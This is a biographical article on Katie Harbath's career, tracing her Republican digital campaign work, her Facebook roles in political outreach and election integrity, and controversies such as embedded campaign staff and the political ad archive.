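# Katie Harbath's career, from Republican digital campaigns to Facebook elections policy and Anchor Change

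## Republican digital campaign work, 2003 to 2011

Katie Harbath is an American consultant on technology and elections. She began in Republican campaigns, spent ten years at Facebook, where she became public policy director for global elections, and left in 2021 to found Anchor Change. Hendrix (2026), in *Katie Harbath on the 'Collision' of Tech and Democracy*, calls her "an influential individual in the trust and safety industry", the profession that writes and enforces online platforms' rules against harm, though he adds that they have mostly sat on opposite sides of the table. Her career is of interest because she saw how campaigns and platforms deal with each other while working for both, first using the internet to win votes for her party and then at the company that ran the largest social network.

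### What a party's digital staff did

A digital strategist runs a campaign's website, email, online advertising and social media. When Harbath took her first job in 2003, social media hardly existed, since Facebook opened in 2004 and Twitter in 2006. The work centred on the website, which carried the party's press releases and its attacks on opponents. Its forms for donating and for leaving an email address mattered more than the text around them. Staff emailed those addresses to ask for donations or turn out volunteers, and they tried to interest friendly bloggers in the party's stories. In late 2008 Mike Connell, a Republican web consultant quoted by HuffPost, described blogs as "an activism channel, a fundraising channel" and admitted that his side was still catching up with that view.

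Online advertising made up less than one percent of what the Bush and Kerry campaigns spent on ads in 2004, according to Greenberger (2010), who promoted political advertising for Google.

Fundraising gave the parties a better reason to care about the internet. Congress had just banned "soft money", the unlimited donations that national parties used to take, and left them with "hard money", which comes in capped amounts. The parties therefore needed a great many donors, and email lists were a cheap way to reach them. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Republican and Democratic national committees still raised and spent more hard money in 2004 than hard and soft money combined in 2000 or 2002. But the total for the Democrats' committee for Senate races fell from $143 million in 2002 to $86.5 million in 2004.

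Harbath worked for three organisations for most of this period. The Republican National Committee (RNC) runs the national party, raising money, organising the convention that nominates the presidential candidate and supporting Republicans at every level. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC) focuses on electing Republicans to the Senate. DCI Group is a private company that the marketing trade publication ClickZ called "a Republican public affairs firm" in its 2011 article *Facebook Hires Republican Party Insider*. Such firms sell campaign methods (press work, advertising, drives to get people to contact their legislators) to clients who want to influence public opinion or a vote in Congress, whether or not they are running for office.

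### Wisconsin, the RNC and the 2004 campaign

Harbath is from Green Bay, Wisconsin, and planned to work in newspapers. She graduated from the University of Wisconsin-Madison in 2003 with majors in journalism and political science, according to the university podcast 1050 Bascom. Her first digital job was as class webmaster, a role Katy Culver assigned her in a course called Mass Media Practices. She told Letters & Science magazine (2022) that she "hated it" because she could not see what the web had to do with her plans to be a print journalist.

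She went to Washington the same year. Charniak (2026) reports in *'Disrupting Politics' details Green Bay native's experiences in D.C. tech* that she had spent 23 years there by 2026 and had started at the RNC. *Key People-Former Mayor Rudy Giuliani (R-NY)*, a directory of staff on Giuliani's later presidential campaign and their previous jobs, gives the most exact description of her RNC work. During the 2004 election cycle she was a senior communications assistant in charge of the RNC's website, GOP.com, and its quarterly magazine, *Rising Tide*. In 2005 she became associate director for "eCommunications".

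Later biographies make the post sound grander. The Center for Journalism Ethics' *Katie Harbath*, a page from her old university, mentions "senior strategic digital roles" at the RNC and elsewhere. Personal Democracy's *Katie Harbath*, a conference biography from her Facebook years, says she led digital strategy at the RNC. Neither is quite false, because running GOP.com in 2004 meant running the party's most visible digital work. But she was a year out of university, her title included the word "assistant", and other people surely set the strategy for a presidential election year.

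*Frequently Asked Questions*, on the site of her own firm, Anchor Change, goes further and credits her with helping to build "the party's first digital operation" at the RNC. Taken literally, this cannot be right, because the RNC already had a website in the 1990s, when she was still at school. It may mean only that the committee's online work was growing into its own department around 2004 and that she was one of the early people in it. Her move from a general communications title to an "eCommunications" one in 2005 would fit that reading, though a change of title is weak evidence of how a department developed.

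The publisher's page for her memoir, Indigo River Publishing's *Disrupting Politics* (2026), mentions "dolphin-suit RNC stunts" but doesn't describe them. The phrase probably refers to the 2004 presidential race, when Republicans accused John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, of flip-flopping on issues and mocked him with references to Flipper, the television dolphin. In June 2004, UPI (2004) reported, two Ohio Republicans set up stadium-size speakers on their lawn and played the *Flipper* theme over a Kerry speech in Columbus. By October, Republicans were also using the joke in House races. Miller (2004), in *The further adventures of Flippy the Dolphin*, relayed a local paper's account of a person dressed as "Flippy" who stood with Republican protesters in an Illinois car park while Melissa Bean, a Democratic candidate for Congress, rallied her supporters. The Republicans then issued a press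 release about the dolphin's adventures.

Neither of those reports mentions Harbath, and the publisher's line doesn't make clear whether she wore the dolphin suit, planned the outings or wrote them up. A communications assistant would plausibly have been involved, since the outings were meant to attract coverage rather than persuade onlookers, and a party website was one place to publish the pictures.

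During her years at the RNC, Harbath formed lasting connections with Mindy Finn and the Leadership Institute. Finn, an RNC colleague, went on to do digital work for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and later joined Twitter. The Leadership Institute trains conservative activists and campaign workers. Harbath took its Internet Activist School in 2005 and returned to teach it while she was at the NRSC.

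### DCI Group, Ohio and the Giuliani campaign

The order of Harbath's next few jobs is less certain. She worked at DCI Group twice, first between the RNC and the Giuliani campaign and again in 2008 and 2009, when she was director of online services. The public record of her career does not include her clients there or the work she did for them, and she has said much less about the firm than about her party jobs.

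Harbath was also communications director for a congressional campaign in Ohio. The Leadership Institute's profile doesn't include the candidate or the year. It places the job after DCI and before Giuliani, which suggests the 2006 midterm elections, but the Giuliani staff directory omits it and lists DCI as her most recent employer. She may have left the firm for a few months and then returned. The post was unusual for her because a communications director is responsible for everything the candidate tells the press and voters, not just the website.

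Rudy Giuliani, the former mayor of New York, filed papers for his presidential bid in November 2006 and withdrew at the end of January 2008. Sources disagree about Harbath's rank on his staff. ClickZ, reporting her move to Facebook in 2011, called her his "e-campaign director". FamousDC, a Washington website that interviewed her and Finn together in 2012, wrote that the two had left the RNC "to head up digital operations for top presidential contenders". The Leadership Institute and the staff directory both list her as deputy eCampaign director, and the directory names Ted Jarrett as the director.

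The title "deputy" is almost certainly correct. The directory dates from March 2009, after the campaign ended, and lists Jarrett and Harbath one above the other. The Leadership Institute was honouring Harbath as its graduate of the week and had no reason to understate her job. The other version may have arisen because Jarrett left early and Harbath ran the operation for a time without the title, but that is a guess. A more ordinary explanation is that someone dropped the word "deputy" from a biography.

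The online tools available to campaigns in that race were still limited. Facebook introduced pages for businesses and other organisations only in late 2007, according to Letters & Science magazine, so Giuliani had that tool for a few months at most. Finn told FamousDC that Twitter was "barely a factor" in the 2008 election. For most of 2007, a Republican presidential campaign's online work still resembled what Harbath had done at GOP.com, with more video.

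### Chief digital strategist at the NRSC

Barack Obama's victory in 2008 changed what Republicans were willing to pay for. The Democrats had used social networks and online fundraising far better, and one interviewee told KPBS (2009), a public broadcaster in San Diego, that the election was "a big wake-up call". Members of both parties were moving online in any case. YouTube's news and politics manager told KPBS that 430 members of Congress, about 80 percent, had signed up for channels on the site in 2009. In October 2009 the RNC relaunched GOP.com, the site Harbath had once looked after. The committee said it hoped supporters would talk to one another and organise events on the site and through Facebook, Twitter and MySpace (AFP, 2009). Democrats pointed out that the site's page of Republican accomplishments listed nothing since 2004.

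Jon Henke, who had directed new media for a Republican communications office, doubted that tools were the party's problem. He complained to HuffPost of "all this talk of what technology we need to build", in an article that argued for finding a message first. The 2010 elections did not settle that argument, because by then the party had both better tools and an unpopular government to run against.

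Harbath joined the NRSC as chief digital strategist in August 2009, and that year the magazine *Campaigns and Elections* named her a "Rising Star". The committee was already using social media before she arrived. Two years earlier, the NRSC (2007) had announced on Twitter a new Facebook group, a website on the Democrat Mark Warner's record of raising taxes, and a video on Senator Max Baucus's "flip-flop" over a tax cut.

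Unlike her earlier positions, much of her new job was persuasion, because Senate candidates have their own staffs and budgets, and a party committee can advise and help them but cannot run their websites. The clearest surviving example is an email she sent to Republican Senate campaigns during the 2010 cycle, which a reporter obtained for ClickZ's *Republicans Tout Voter Data Matched Ad Targeting on AOL*. She wrote that the RNC had shared voter data with the internet company AOL over the weekend, so campaigns could now "target Republicans by precinct, gender, age and voting habits (Hard-R to Soft-R)".

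The method behind this starts with the voter file. States keep lists of registered voters, with their names, addresses and which elections they voted in, but never whom they voted for. The parties collect these lists and add their own estimates, such as "Hard-R to Soft-R", which runs from dependable Republicans to people who only lean Republican. An advertising company then matches the people on the lists to users it can identify and sorts the matches into groups. A campaign chooses a group, such as soft Republicans over 60 in certain precincts, and the company shows the ad only to them. The campaign pays for fewer wasted views, and it can send one message to people who need persuading and another to people who only need reminding to vote.

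ClickZ noted that AOL could already target by the criteria in the email and that the RNC's data added one more layer. The technique was not new. Campaigns had matched voter files to online audiences as early as 2004, and the RNC had sent its national database to an outside data company for matching in 2007. By Harbath's own wording, the RNC had supplied the data. Her contribution was to know what an advertising platform had just made possible and to tell the campaigns about it on a Monday morning, in terms they could act on. Facebook soon hired her to do much the same work from the platform's side.

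The National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), which did for House candidates what the NRSC did for Senate candidates, had to push campaigns to advertise online. ClickZ's *NRCC Prodded Winning House Republicans to Use Web Ads* describes the arguments that the committee's digital staff used on Bob Dold's campaign outside Chicago. Television time there was expensive, and races for governor and senator were competing for the same slots. Dold's team had already bought some online ads, which made it easier to persuade. Some accounts of Harbath's career mistakenly connect her NRSC job with the House elections of 2010, but she worked on Senate races.

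Among those, the January 2010 special election in Massachusetts became the showpiece. Scott Brown, a Republican, won the seat Ted Kennedy had held for decades, and The Hill's *Google, Facebook prepare for political ad bonanza in midterm elections* reported that he had used Google ads, mobile applications and text messages to bring out voters. Greenberger put the online share of Brown's ad spending at 10 percent, compared with less than 1 percent in 2004. But Greenberger was promoting the product, and he called Brown's figure the peak so far, so most campaigns spent a smaller share. Harbath had been at the NRSC for five months by then, but nothing connects her with Brown's online campaign in particular.

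Campaigns were also taking up Facebook in these months. The Hill found that the company had two people on its political advertising team. By the end of the year, ClickZ's *The Top 7 Digital Trends That Made the 2010 Election Tick* was calling 2010 "the first big election year for Facebook advertising". Nearly every campaign had made a page, and several bought ads to collect more "likes", because each new follower would see the campaign's messages and fundraising appeals. Pete Snyder, whose firm did the online work for Roy Blunt's Senate campaign in Missouri, expected such ads to become "a mainstay of campaigns". Republicans gained six Senate seats that November, too few for a majority, and nobody can say how many votes the online work changed.

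After the election, Facebook approached Harbath, and she started there on 28 February 2011. Alex Skatell, who had run new media for the Republican Governors Association, took over her post at the NRSC. She had worked in Republican politics for less than eight years, even counting her time at DCI Group. Her firm's site gives the length as "a decade" in one answer and "over a decade" in another. It also lists her whole career up to 2026 as 25 years, while Charniak counts 23. A start in 2001 would roughly account for both the decade and the 25 years, but she was a student in Madison that year, and the site lists no political work from that time.

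## Bringing politicians onto Facebook, 2011 to 2016

By early 2011 Facebook had good reasons to want a Republican in its Washington office. The party had just won the House of Representatives, its presidential primaries were approaching, and the office had no Republicans. Harbath was the first, according to a 2022 *Wall Street Journal* profile that Election Law Blog excerpted. Anchor Change says on its website that Facebook needed somebody with Republican credibility whom Democrats would also trust.

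ClickZ also reported that some Republican digital consultants were complaining about a change to Facebook's ad system, which they believed was hurting their campaigns on the site. Facebook said it was working on the issue. Harbath would understand the complaint, because she had spent the previous year and a half advising Senate campaigns.

Harbath's title was associate manager, policy. Facebook considered the job a customer service position serving legislators, their staff, congressional committees and campaigns. Until then, Adam Conner and Andrew Noyes of the public policy staff had handled most of this work, and Noyes was also the team's communications manager. Harbath now worked with Republicans while a counterpart worked with Democrats, which made sense because campaigns don't like showing their plans to people from the other party.

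"Customer service" fairly described Harbath's daily tasks, but ClickZ guessed that she would also promote Facebook advertising to campaigns. She belonged to the policy team, which dealt with governments on the company's behalf, so a congressman who needed help with his page might later vote on a bill about Facebook.

### What the outreach consisted of

According to the *Journal* profile, Harbath first had to persuade sceptical members of Congress that a young social network was good for elections. She and her colleagues then taught willing offices and campaigns to use it.

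She described that teaching most fully in *Hashtag Politics* (2017), an article in Endeavors, the University of North Carolina's research magazine. She told campaigns about new products, "just stuff they don't know that are even options", but much of the work was answering their questions about how to do something or how to think about it. Facebook's staff then put them in touch with a suitable vendor or sent them the technical specifications. She had done something similar at the NRSC when she emailed campaigns about AOL's new voter data, but now she was describing her own employer's product.

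Some of the outreach consisted of product demonstrations. At the 2016 Democratic convention in Philadelphia, Facebook took over a converted bar where visitors could try a virtual reality headset, join a live broadcast and watch Instagram posts appear on large screens.

Abroad, Harbath sometimes gave the same lesson to heads of state in person. She told Charniak about a meeting with Juan Manuel Santos, then president of Colombia: "I'm sitting there across from a sitting President explaining how Facebook works". She showed him how to use the site to talk to his constituents. In her memoir she counts the meeting among her "holy smokes" moments. Her firm's site mentions heads of state on four continents and trips to the European Parliament.

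Harbath's job also included Election Day reminders, the notices that tell Facebook users in a country that it is time to vote. According to Anchor Change, she coded these reminders "for every country on earth" and did it alone for two years, before Facebook had a product team for elections. "Every country" must be an exaggeration, since many hold no national election in a given two years, and "coding" may mean filling in an internal tool more than writing software. There is no second account to check the claim against. If it is roughly right, Facebook was sending messages about voting to users around the world and had left the job to one person in its policy office, and nobody seems to have considered the reminders risky.

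The early thinking was optimistic. *Katie Harbath — On Democracy and Tech*, a podcast page about her, says the first conversations were about raising turnout and informing people about issues and candidates. YesPress' *Anchor Change*, an unsigned profile that doesn't source its quotations, quotes her as saying that she first expected social media to bring "greater transparency from governments". The reasoning was presumably that a politician with a page could address voters without going through a newspaper, voters could answer in public, and a government that had to face its citizens every day would find it harder to hide things.

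The belief was also convenient for Facebook, because every step of it required more politicians to use Facebook more. Harbath told Letters & Science magazine that "we wanted 2016 to be known as the Facebook election", meaning the one in which people got their news there and candidates spoke directly to voters. The weakest assumption was that direct contact makes politicians more open, since officials still decide what to publish on their pages. Harbath began to doubt the premise during 2016.

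### How large the team became

YesPress describes Harbath as "Person #2" doing this work when she joined in 2011. That fits ClickZ's report if Noyes, who mainly handled communications, is not counted. The *Journal* profile, as copied on the site of the speakers' agency WWSG, gives the largest figure for later years, saying she oversaw as many as 60 employees who trained political parties.

Her biographies instead describe two teams. According to the Atlantic Council, a think tank where she became a fellow, she set up and ran a team of 30 that handled elections worldwide. She also "played a significant role" in creating a second team, of more than 30, to get governments and elected officials onto Facebook and Instagram. The Center for Journalism Ethics gives the same two numbers. They add up to about 60, which is probably where the *Journal*'s figure comes from. If so, only about half of the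 60 did outreach, and the biographies don't say she led that half, though she may have managed both teams for a while.

Facebook did not publish the number of people working on its political efforts. Campaign for Accountability's *Partisan Programming* (2018), a critical report by a watchdog group, counted 32 employees and interns on LinkedIn who had done such work, more than half of whom had previously worked in politics or government. The count misses anyone without a LinkedIn profile. The report also cites an executive who told Bloomberg that the group could grow to hundreds at the peak of an election, when it drew in lawyers, security staff and others from the policy team.

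### Embedded staff in the 2016 campaigns

Facebook began offering to embed employees in presidential campaign teams in 2012, according to Campaign for Accountability. By 2016 Harbath was global politics and government outreach director and oversaw the teams that worked with the presidential campaigns. Tech Transparency Project's *Derailing Democracy* (2020) records that she likened the programme to "customer service plus".

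In October 2017, two communications scholars, Daniel Kreiss and Shannon McGregor, made public how much the "plus" covered. For *Technology Firms Shape Political Communication*, they interviewed staff at Facebook, Twitter, Google and Microsoft, as well as digital and social media directors from the 2016 campaigns, and observed the companies at the Democratic convention. Endeavors reports 14 interviews. The scholars' own BuzzFeed News article, *Forget Russian Trolls. Facebook's Own Staff Helped Win The Election*, mentions "dozens", which perhaps includes interviews they did not use in the paper.

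They found that Facebook, Twitter and Google staff did much more than sell ads, acting as "quasi-digital consultants" who contributed to strategy, content and execution. The companies wanted advertising revenue, marketing, and good relations with people who might later regulate them. The companies had also organised their political staff by party, and Harbath's hiring in 2011 looks like an early example of this.

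The help was available to both main campaigns, but they used it very differently. Hillary Clinton had more than 200 digital staff of her own. Donald Trump had few, and Gary Coby, his director of digital advertising, told the scholars he had required companies that wanted his business to "send bodies to us in Texas", where the campaign had its digital office. VICE News' *Trump campaign had help from 8 Silicon Valley staffers* (2017) reported that at least eight people from technology companies helped the campaign, including two Facebook employees. A Republican official told VICE that they came several times a week and advised on whom to target and how much the campaign would have to spend to reach them. An unnamed company representative said Clinton's side "viewed us as vendors rather than consultants".

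Facebook employees who helped a campaign write more engaging ads also helped it buy space more cheaply. Facebook's ad auction weighed each bid by an estimate of how likely users were to click, like or comment, according to Antonio García Martínez, a former Facebook executive quoted by Campaign for Accountability. If an ad was ten times more likely to get a response than a rival's, its bid counted as ten times higher.

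Some of the most striking examples in the coverage came from other companies. *How Facebook, Google and Twitter 'embeds' helped Trump in 2016*, the Benton Institute's digest of Politico's report on the study, mentions staff who prepared candidates' replies to likely attacks in debates, but Ali-Jae Henke, who described doing that, worked for Google. Harbath and her colleague Crystal Patterson, who dealt with the Clinton campaign, described their own work in milder terms. Harbath called it an "advisory role", and Patterson talked about bouncing ideas around and putting some fun back into the campaign's routine. Both had every reason to be modest, and Coby had reason to boast about what he got from the companies.

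Facebook defended itself by saying that it treated everyone alike. In The Salt Lake Tribune's *The Trump campaign viewed Facebook, Twitter teams as quasi-advisers in 2016* (2017), a spokesman said that campaigns decided how much help they wanted and made their own strategic decisions. After Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, testified to Congress in April 2018, Facebook (2018) told Senator Maggie Hassan in writing that "no one from Facebook was assigned full-time to the Trump campaign". In its answers to the House, the company added that it had offered both campaigns identical support, and that neither could "hand pick" the people it worked with.

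Most of this is compatible with what the campaign staff described, since someone who came in several days a week was not there full-time. Brad Parscale, Trump's digital director, said he had asked for Republicans, but Facebook organised its staff by party, so he would have got Republicans without choosing anyone. The claim that the offers were "identical" is harder to accept, because the same offer was worth much more to the campaign with the small staff. Kreiss thought this could be good, since it might level the field between candidates with and without huge digital teams. Adam Sharp, who had run Twitter's political work, also defended the practice and thought Parscale exaggerated it.

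Facebook's help to campaigns also raised a legal question, because American corporations may not donate to a federal candidate's campaign and free services can count as a donation. Representative John Sarbanes, a Democrat, told Facebook that help outside the normal course of business, or on better terms than commercial clients received, could be illegal. Facebook replied that it advised campaigns as it would any other large advertiser with a managed account, and Parscale also disputed that the help was "free". Campaign for Accountability thought the service went further, and pointed to a job advertisement in which Facebook called its government and politics team "an external arm" of the company. The advertisement is good evidence that the team's purpose was broader than sales, but much weaker evidence on the legal question, which would need a comparison with what Facebook did for a commercial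 client with the same budget, such as a car maker.

None of these sources can show how many votes the help affected. Kreiss and McGregor wrote that routine advertising on the platforms probably mattered far more than Russian trolls. They called this speculation, although their article's headline was worded much more confidently.

Facebook later said it would stop giving campaigns strategic support on site and would publish its advice on a website for all campaigns. In October 2020, the Tech Transparency Project found employees who still described their jobs in much the same way as before. One wrote on LinkedIn that she was working to ensure every Democrat in or running for federal office used Facebook "to the height of their potential". The group found no explicit mention of staff working inside campaigns that year.

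### The Bloomberg report

In December 2017, Lauren Etter, Vernon Silver and Sarah Frier of Bloomberg examined the work of Harbath's unit worldwide in *How Facebook's Political Unit Enables the Dark Art of Digital Propaganda*. They wrote that the unit was neutral in the sense that it worked with "nearly anyone seeking or securing power". They reported that it had embedded employees with Trump after Clinton declined a similar offer, and had trained the Philippine campaign of Rodrigo Duterte, a politician known for encouraging extrajudicial killings. They also reported that it had helped develop the online presence of Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi, who by then had more Facebook followers than any other world leader, and had helped the anti-immigrant Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) win its first seats in Germany's national parliament. Hendrix read these main charges back to Harbath in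 his 2026 interview.

The evidence is strongest for the American case, which Coby and Parscale both described themselves. The claim about the AfD rests on the party's own campaign staff, who could say that Facebook helped them but could hardly say how many seats that help won them. The report and Facebook's account to Congress differ less on Clinton than they seem to, because her campaign turned down on-site staff but still had Patterson as its contact.

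Harbath replied to Bloomberg by email that Facebook was "proud to work with the thousands of elected officials around the world" who used it to communicate with constituents and hear about local issues. This was nearly the same as the premise of Facebook's work with politicians in 2011. Her reply was about elected officials, but three of Bloomberg's four examples were about parties and candidates trying to win an election.

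Harbath could have made a better case by pointing out that a company that trains some lawful parties and turns others away is taking sides in an election, and that few people would want Facebook to decide which German parties deserve help. But that only addresses favouritism. Bloomberg's complaint was that some of the clients were dangerous and that Facebook had made them better at using a very powerful product, and training their opponents too doesn't remove that worry.

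Hendrix told Harbath that her memoir gave him the sense she might write the statement differently now. Earlier in the conversation, she had distinguished between making a decision with the information available at the time and looking back on it five, ten or twenty years later. People can decide with "all of the good intentions in the world", she said, and still not get the outcome they expected. That is a reasonable account of her motives but a less convincing one of what anyone could have foreseen, because Duterte's views on killing suspected criminals were well known when he ran for president.

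## Protecting elections at Facebook and leaving, 2016 to 2021

Harbath dates the start of Facebook's slide to 9 May 2016, according to Letters & Science magazine. That day, Filipinos elected Duterte president, and Americans learned that a former contractor was accusing Facebook of keeping conservative stories out of "trending topics", its list of popular news. In National Geographic's *In this country, social media is successfully rewriting an autocratic past*, she calls it the date "when I started to reckon with the downsides of the internet".

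Facebook had prepared for the Philippine vote in its usual way, with a button at the top of eligible voters' feeds for telling friends that they were voting. According to TechPinas' *Facebook 'I'm A Voter' Button Encourages Pinoys To Participate in the Elections* (2016), it was the first such button in the country, where Facebook had 51 million users. Harbath had been setting up Election Day notices like this for years, but they had no effect on false stories in the same feeds.

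She was already telling the story this way within two years, so the choice of date is less likely to be hindsight. *Curing "Patient Zero"* (2021), a book chapter on the Philippines, quotes a talk she gave in Germany in 2018, in which she called the Philippines "patient zero" and said that Brexit and Trump's nomination came after it. Her public statements had been slower to change, since she gave Bloomberg her "proud" comment as late as December 2017.

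The two stories of 9 May also required opposite remedies. Critics of the Philippine election wanted Facebook to act against more content, while American conservatives believed it was already suppressing too much conservative content. Any tougher rule against falsehoods was likely to anger those conservatives, and Harbath was an obvious person for them to complain to because Facebook had hired her partly for her standing with Republicans.

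### Russian ads and Cambridge Analytica

In October 2017 Facebook gave Congress more than 3,000 advertisements that appeared to come from the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that posed as ordinary Americans online. Kaplan (2017) wrote in *Improving Enforcement and Transparency of Ads on Facebook* that the ads had run between 2015 and 2017 and that many seemed designed to amplify racial and social divisions. Joel Kaplan, who ran Facebook's policy team and was Harbath's boss, said the ads had broken the rule against fake accounts. Much of the content would have been acceptable from a real American, so banning certain messages would not have solved the problem, and Facebook needed to know who was buying the ads.

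The scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Trump's campaign, followed in March 2018. A researcher had built a personality quiz on Facebook that collected data about the people who took it and their friends, which Facebook then allowed. He broke Facebook's rules by passing the data to the firm. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people were affected, most of whom had never opened the quiz.

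Harbath has cited the scandal as an example of how a decision can have unknowable long-term consequences. The notes to *The Election Whisperer* (2026), an episode of Talkin' Politics & Religion Without Killin' Each Other, trace it to Open Graph, which opened Facebook's data to outside developers in 2010, the year before she arrived. "Unknowable" seems generous, because although nobody could have predicted this particular firm, it was not hard to see a problem with apps that collected data on people who had never installed them.

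After 2016, Harbath's job shifted from promoting Facebook to stopping foreign governments, criminals and troll farms from abusing it, as she recalls in Fox Business' *Facebook's former elections boss now questions social media's impact on politics*, a reprint of the 2022 *Wall Street Journal* profile. The new work, called election integrity, meant protecting elections from interference, deception and abuse on the platform. She was still signing company posts as "Global Politics and Government Outreach Director" in January 2019, so for about two years she was responsible both for helping politicians use Facebook and for explaining how it would police political activity. She knew how campaigns behaved, which must have helped with the second task, but she also had relationships with them to protect.

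### Making political ads public

Her best-documented work from these years is on advertising. Facebook first considered banning political ads altogether. In *Hard Questions* (2018), Harbath and Steve Satterfield, a colleague on the policy team, argued that a ban would favour incumbents and rich candidates, and hurt people running for local office most, because online ads cost less than television or print. They added that the argument inside the company "was not about revenue", because checking advertisers would be expensive.

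Harbath gave a more complicated account of the company's worries in 2021, when she spoke to Daniel Kreiss, who had studied her embedded staff, on a podcast from CITAP, a research centre at the University of North Carolina. She said the first reaction to the idea of disclosure rules had been "Oh my God, we can never do this", because ordinary commercial advertisers as well as political ones "would go through the roof". The idea looked less bad after some conversations. She was talking about disclosure, not a ban, so the two accounts don't strictly conflict, but commercial fears were evidently part of the discussion.

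Facebook then had to define a political ad. Harbath explained to Kreiss that campaign finance law applies according to who buys the ad, and requires candidates and political committees to include a certain disclaimer. That doesn't work when nobody has identified the buyer, so Facebook went by the ad's content instead and required anyone whose ad touched certain subjects to go through the checks. Ads naming a candidate were easy to classify, but many of the Russian ads didn't name a candidate and stirred up anger over social issues.

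The bills then under discussion used phrases like "any issue that is of national importance", which ad reviewers can't apply. Facebook turned to the Comparative Agendas Project, an academic effort that classifies what governments work on, and drew up a first list of 20 issues. An ad counted as political if it took a position on one of them to influence public debate or a vote. Harbath gave reporters examples in Facebook's *Q&A on Transparency for Electoral and Issue Ads* (2018), the transcript of a press call. Ads arguing about student loan policy or for shorter prison sentences would need a label, but a university's ad for applicants or an ad for a true-crime series would not. The post with Satterfield gives a harder case, in which an immigration lawyer's ad became political only if it included a line in favour of immigration reform.

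The system opened in the United States on 24 May 2018. Political advertisers now had to prove their identity and location, partly by entering a code that Facebook sent by post, and to state at the top of each ad who had paid for it. Facebook then put the ad in a searchable public archive that showed roughly how much the buyer had spent, how often the ad had appeared, and the age, gender and location of the people who saw it. Fortune (2018) looked up an immigration ad by John Rose, a candidate for Congress in Tennessee, and found between 1,000 and 5,000 views, mostly by men aged 35 to 44. Facebook kept each ad for seven years, which Harbath said would cover a senator's six-year term.

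The archive had gaps from the start. When a *Washington Post* reporter asked whether it would show the groups an advertiser had tried to reach, Rob Leathern, who led the product work, replied that it showed who had actually seen the ad. Harbath had once told Senate campaigns to aim at "Hard-R to Soft-R" voters, and a campaign that did so on Facebook in 2018 could still keep that targeting private.

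Steven Levy of *Wired* asked about groups with misleading names, since a voter learns little from "paid for by" if the payer is a front. Harbath answered that this was "exactly why we are having the archive", so that watchdogs, reporters and regulators could look into who was behind the ads. Her answer was fair, but it left the investigating to outsiders. Three years later she told Kreiss that letting advertisers type whatever disclaimer they liked "didn't work".

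News publishers objected too, because Facebook treated an article about a candidate as a political ad if the publisher paid to promote it. Facebook promised to distinguish news from advocacy in the archive. To enforce the rules, it planned to hire 3,000 to 4,000 more reviewers and asked users to report unlabeled political ads.

The *Journal* profile reports that Harbath still considers this work groundbreaking, and the work deserves much of that praise. No federal law required the archive, and it gave journalists and scholars a record of political messages that previously only the people targeted could see. But she admits that Facebook acted under pressure over the Russian ads and Cambridge Analytica. She also told Kreiss that she wished the government had specified how to define an issue ad and what identification to require.

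### The 2018 midterms and Brazil

Harbath's own role is easiest to see in the American midterm elections of November 2018. She was one of four speakers on a press call 48 days before the vote, recorded in Facebook's *Q&A on Upcoming US and Brazil Elections* (2018). The archive held more than a million ads by then, and she described a tool, still being tested with academics and journalists, that let their software search it directly. She also announced a voter registration drive with TurboVote, a service that helps people register, and explained how Facebook would protect campaign staff from hackers by getting them to use two-factor authentication and by monitoring for threats.

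Samidh Chakrabarti, who ran the elections product work, said Facebook was setting up a "war room" in Menlo Park so that engineers, data scientists, lawyers and policy staff could make decisions quickly in one place. They had rehearsed bad scenarios, such as a burst of posts meant to keep people from voting in the last days before the election. He also cited a Stanford study that found interactions with fake news sites on Facebook had fallen by more than half since 2016.

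Harbath's role in Brazil's October election is less clear. According to the Center for Journalism Ethics, she was involved in major elections "for every country around the globe", including Brazil. On the call, however, it was Monica Guise Rosina of Facebook Brazil who described the work there, which included briefing more than 1,000 judges, prosecutors and clerks across 14 states, working with three fact-checking partners, and introducing the ad transparency tools, which Brazil was the first country after the United States to adopt. Harbath probably contributed more through the tools and the global team than through anything she did in Brazil.

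The reporters were more skeptical than the speakers. A Reuters journalist cited Atlantic Council research on Brazil, which found that three of the four most popular articles about corruption, a main theme of the campaign, were factually incorrect. Greg Marra, from the news feed team, spoke of progress and an arms race. A BuzzFeed reporter asked about false stories that moved to WhatsApp, a Facebook-owned service where nobody outside a chat could see them. Chakrabarti referred him to WhatsApp's team.

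Harbath also negotiated or announced partnerships with outside organisations. In May 2018, Harbath (2018) wrote in *Announcing New Election Partnership With the Atlantic Council* that Facebook could not solve these problems on its own. In September she added the International Republican Institute and the National Democratic Institute, which support elections and parties abroad and could tell Facebook what they saw there. In January 2019, Harbath and Chakrabarti (2019) wrote in *Expanding Our Efforts to Protect Elections in 2019* that Facebook removed fake accounts, limited the spread of false news and had more than 30,000 people working on safety and security.

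### Speaking for Facebook, though not to Congress

Hendrix first met Harbath after the 2016 election, at a round table in New York where civil society groups were drafting recommendations for Facebook. She told him her job at such meetings was to explain the company's approach and then take the criticism back to its internal teams. Letters & Science magazine reports that, as a public spokesperson, she took much of the blame from outside and inside the company.

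Harbath does not appear to have testified at the congressional hearings of these years. Zuckerberg testified in April 2018, and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee that September with Twitter's Jack Dorsey (Pressman 2018, *Here Are Some Highlights From Facebook and Twitter's Senate Testimony*). Facebook's written statement on election integrity to a House committee in May 2019 came from Gleicher (2019), its head of cybersecurity policy. Anchor Change says only that Harbath ran the elections team "through" the first hearings. She may well have helped the witnesses prepare, since the questions were about her subject, but this is an inference from her job.

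### Escalations, defensibility and the people who said no

When Kreiss asked whether outside pressure drove Facebook's election policies, Harbath said they usually came from "a combination of things": changing events, new complaints from the press and policymakers, expert advice, and tests of whether a technical fix worked. She didn't think the company was working towards "any true north star of what is 'right'", and said that you keep adjusting to find the best thing to do at the time.

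The *Journal* profile gives a harsher picture of the same process. She says that as criticism grew, executives put heavy weight on "defensibility", the company's word for judging a policy partly by how well it would withstand outside attack. "Eighty percent of my time was spent doing escalations", she said, meaning potential public-relations crises and complaints from prominent people. Even if her estimate was high and the true share was half, she would have had little time for planning, which she later accused the company of neglecting.

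Defensibility is a reasonable test, because a company that limits political speech should be able to explain its rules in public, and a rule that it drops at the first complaint protects nobody. But the test favors whoever complains loudest. A senator whose post loses reach will call the company, while most users won't notice that they see slightly more false news each week.

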